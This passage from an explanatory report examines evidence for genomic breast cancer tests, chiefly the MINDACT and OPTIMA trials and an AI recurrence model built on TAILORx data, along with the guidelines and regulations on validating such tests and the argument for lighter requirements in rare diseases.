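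The most important group was the 1,550 women with high clinical risk and low genomic risk. Among those who went without chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 92.5%, just above the 92% minimum the researchers had set in advance. When the women were compared by assigned treatment, the figures were 94.4% without chemotherapy and 95.9% with it after five years, and 89.4% and 92.0% after eight years. Nearly all of the eight-year difference came from women aged 50 or under, for whom it was about five percentage points.

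MINDACT also showed that a change in laboratory materials can alter an established assay's results. In 2009, a change in the solution used to extract RNA shifted the signature's risk scores for several months. After correcting the problem, the laboratory reclassified about 160 women's tumours from high-risk to low-risk.

### Prosigna and the OPTIMA trial

Prosigna is based on PAM50, a 50-gene signature that researchers built to sort breast tumours into biological subtypes. UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers can help millions of breast cancer* (2026) traces it to work that began in the early 2000s. Researchers trained the subtype classifier on 189 samples. Before the trial, they had validated the Prosigna score on stored tissue from about 2,500 women in two completed studies.

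The OPTIMA trial enrolled 4,429 patients aged 40 or over with oestrogen-sensitive breast cancer and a high clinical risk. Most had cancer in their lymph nodes. Half were assigned chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy. The other half had a Prosigna test, and only those with a score above 60 received chemotherapy. *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (Kalinsky, 2026) reports that patients did not know which half they were in.

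The researchers agreed with patients and doctors beforehand that they would accept a loss of up to three percentage points in five-year survival without invasive breast cancer, according to the University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026). CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) gives the results:

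| | Chemotherapy for all | Guided by Prosigna |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Score of 60 or lower | 94.8% | 93.6% |

The loss was 1.5 percentage points overall and 1.2 among low scorers, and the trial ruled out a loss of more than about two points in either group. Some of the overall difference must be due to chance, because high scorers received the same treatment in both halves of the trial, yet these figures imply that about 86% of them did well in one half and 83% in the other.

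About two thirds of the patients had low scores, so roughly two people avoid chemotherapy for every three tests, according to AJMC. The researchers estimate that this could spare more than 5,000 NHS patients in the UK from chemotherapy each year.

Median follow-up was only four years, and Kalinsky notes that at least half of recurrences in this type of cancer come after the fifth year. But chemotherapy reduces recurrence mostly in the first five years, so a large difference seems unlikely to appear later. About 90% of the patients were White, and few patients with low scores had cancer in four or more lymph nodes.

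OPTIMA may also explain why chemotherapy seemed to help younger women in the earlier trials. Chemotherapy often shuts down the ovaries, which slows oestrogen-sensitive cancers. Premenopausal women in OPTIMA took ovary-suppressing drugs for at least three years, and those with low scores did about as well without chemotherapy as with it. In RxPONDER, a trial of Oncotype DX in women with one to three affected lymph nodes, only about 16% of premenopausal women on hormone therapy alone had their ovaries suppressed.

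A cancer specialist quoted in The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* finds the results of TAILORx, RxPONDER, MINDACT and OPTIMA remarkably consistent, across about 18,000 patients and three different tests. That agreement is reassuring, but a trial like OPTIMA could succeed even if its test did not identify which patients benefit from chemotherapy. If chemotherapy raised every OPTIMA patient's chance of a good outcome by only two percentage points, whatever their score, withholding it from two thirds of them at random would lower the average by about 1.3 points. That would probably have met the trial's three-point limit too.

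These trials show that patients with favourable scores can do well without chemotherapy, which is what those patients need to know. They don't show that chemotherapy helps patients with unfavourable scores, because nearly all of those patients received it. The evidence for that benefit comes mainly from the older trials with stored samples.

### The AI model built on TAILORx

A completed trial with stored tumours is also well suited to building new classifiers. The TAILORx team published an AI-based test in September 2026, according to ECOG-ACRIN's *A new AI-powered test offers more accurate prediction of breast cancer recurrence* (2026). The test appears to be the model the team presented at a conference in December 2025.

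The model described in the ASCO Post's *Can Multimodal AI Models Predict Distant Recurrence Risk* combines images of tumour slides, clinical features and gene expression. The researchers used 4,462 tumour samples, 63% for training and 37% for testing. The model's larger gene panel had 99 genes, 42 from five commercial tests and 57 that varied a lot between tumours. The main aim was to predict recurrences after the fifth year, which Oncotype DX does poorly.

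On 1,621 held-out patients, the model had a C-index of 0.733 for recurrence, compared with 0.631 for Oncotype DX, according to Particle.news' *AI Multimodal Model Outperforms Oncotype DX for Long-Term Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*. For late distant recurrence, the figures were 0.705 and 0.527. The C-index, a version of the AUROC for follow-up data, measures how often, of two patients, the one whose cancer returns sooner has the higher score. With that many test patients, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

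The comparison puts Oncotype DX at a disadvantage, though. In TAILORx, the Oncotype score determined who got chemotherapy. High scorers all received it, which prevented some of their recurrences and made the score look less accurate than it would have without treatment. The AI model also used clinical features, such as tumour size, that the Oncotype score leaves out. A fairer comparison would be with RSClin, an existing tool that adds tumour size, grade and age to the Oncotype score.

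The held-out patients also came from the same trial as the training patients, with the same entry rules and laboratory work. The result therefore shows that the model ranks patients well within TAILORx, but not yet that it will do so elsewhere. A C-index also doesn't show whether a predicted 10% risk is accurate. No trial has shown that patients do better when doctors act on the model, for example by prolonging hormone therapy in women with a high risk of late recurrence. The model is at about the stage Oncotype DX had reached with its 2004 validation paper, or slightly earlier.

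### What rules and guidelines require

No authority requires all three levels of evidence. Two guidelines for researchers come closest to covering external validation and calibration, but neither is legally binding.

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Authors should state how they divided their data, how they measured performance, including calibration, and how others can obtain the full model to test it. A paper can satisfy the checklist with no external validation or with terrible calibration, as long as it reports this clearly.

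PROBAST+AI, published in the same journal in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. It covers model development and evaluation separately, with questions about the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers consider whether the researchers assessed calibration as well as ranking and dealt with overfitting. A study that reported only training accuracy would do very badly. The original 2019 PROBAST was stricter on one point, because reviewers using it had to consider marking down any new model without external validation unless its dataset was very large.

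The European Union's regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which has applied since May 2022, requires manufacturers to show scientific validity (that the marker is linked to the condition), analytical performance and clinical performance. Cancer and genetic tests generally fall into the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess them before sale. Many older tests have until the end of 2028 to comply. Hospitals may make tests for their own patients under lighter rules, but from the end of 2030 they must justify not using an equivalent commercial test. The European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation in December 2025.

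In the United States, the rules depend on who runs the test. A company that sells a kit to other laboratories needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and MammaPrint and Prosigna have both been through that process. A test that a laboratory designs and runs only on its own premises is called a laboratory-developed test. Oncotype DX and most tests for rare diseases are in this group. The FDA had long chosen not to enforce its device rules against such tests. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in enforcement over four years, but laboratory associations sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025. The FDA did not appeal and withdrew the rule that September.

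Laboratory-developed tests remain subject mainly to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 law on laboratory quality. The law covers analytical validity but not clinical validity or utility. New York State also reviews clinical validity for tests on its residents.

| Rule or guideline | External validation | Calibration of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Report it if done | Report how it was measured |
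| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers judge how performance was tested | Reviewers check that it was assessed |
| EU regulation | Clinical performance for the intended use, but no set number of outside hospitals | Not specified |
| CLIA | Not required | Not required |

In the EU regulation and the CLIA rules, "calibration" means setting instruments against a reference material. The EU regulation's examples of clinical performance measures include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. A classifier could do well on these measures even if its predicted risks were much too extreme.

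FDA clearance isn't evidence of clinical utility. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) describes software that estimates a breast cancer patient's chance of staying free of recurrence for five and ten years. The software received 510(k) clearance in October 2026, which means the FDA judged it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In a retrospective study, its high-risk category had a hazard ratio of 2.81 for recurrence. That indicates the tool is useful for ranking patients by risk, but doctors will read its output as percentages, and a hazard ratio doesn't measure how accurate those percentages are.

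The demand for evidence of clinical utility comes mostly from insurers, health services and the panels that write treatment guidelines. US guidelines still favoured Oncotype DX over Prosigna when the OPTIMA results came out, and Kalinsky thinks it is time to revisit them. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence will use the results when it decides whether to widen access to Prosigna.

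### The case for lighter requirements

Many laboratory directors and patient groups argue that demanding all this evidence also does harm. OPTIMA began recruiting in 2017 and reported in 2026. If more than 5,000 British patients a year could have avoided chemotherapy, tens of thousands had it unnecessarily while the trial ran. Critics of the FDA's 2024 rule also warned that hospitals would drop tests for small groups of patients instead of paying to have each test reviewed.

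The argument is strongest for rare diseases. A trial designed like OPTIMA, with a three-point margin and about 90% of patients expected to do well, needs roughly 3,400 patients for a 90% chance of success. In a country with 100 new cases a year, recruitment would take 34 years even if every patient joined. Even a decent external validation may not be feasible, because some of the tumour types in Capper and colleagues' brain-tumour classifier had only eight reference samples.

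The methylation classifier for brain tumours is the best example of a test whose clinical use was justified without a randomised trial. It had a locked version, a large prospective comparison with pathologists' diagnoses, and results from other centres. Doctors already knew how to treat most of the tumours it identified, so a more accurate diagnosis was likely to lead to better treatment. A randomised trial would have added little for most patients, and would have been hard to justify to those whose diagnosis was probably wrong. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification makes a methylation profile essential for diagnosing at least one rare brain tumour.

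The same reasoning doesn't apply to a signature used to withhold a standard drug or to choose between two drugs. A pathologist can't check such a recommendation under a microscope, and a wrong one may go unnoticed for years. The Duke trials used signatures of this kind to decide which treatment to offer patients.

It therefore makes sense to vary the requirement for a randomised trial with the decision at stake and the number of patients available. A shortage of patients is a much weaker reason to skip the simpler steps. A team with 40 patients can lock its classifier, publish its code and send it to another hospital for a blinded test on whatever cases that hospital has. Regulators can also allow early use of a test for a rare disease on condition that laboratories record every result and outcome. Even the FDA rule that the court struck down would have exempted many hospital tests from full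 review if they met a need that no approved test met.
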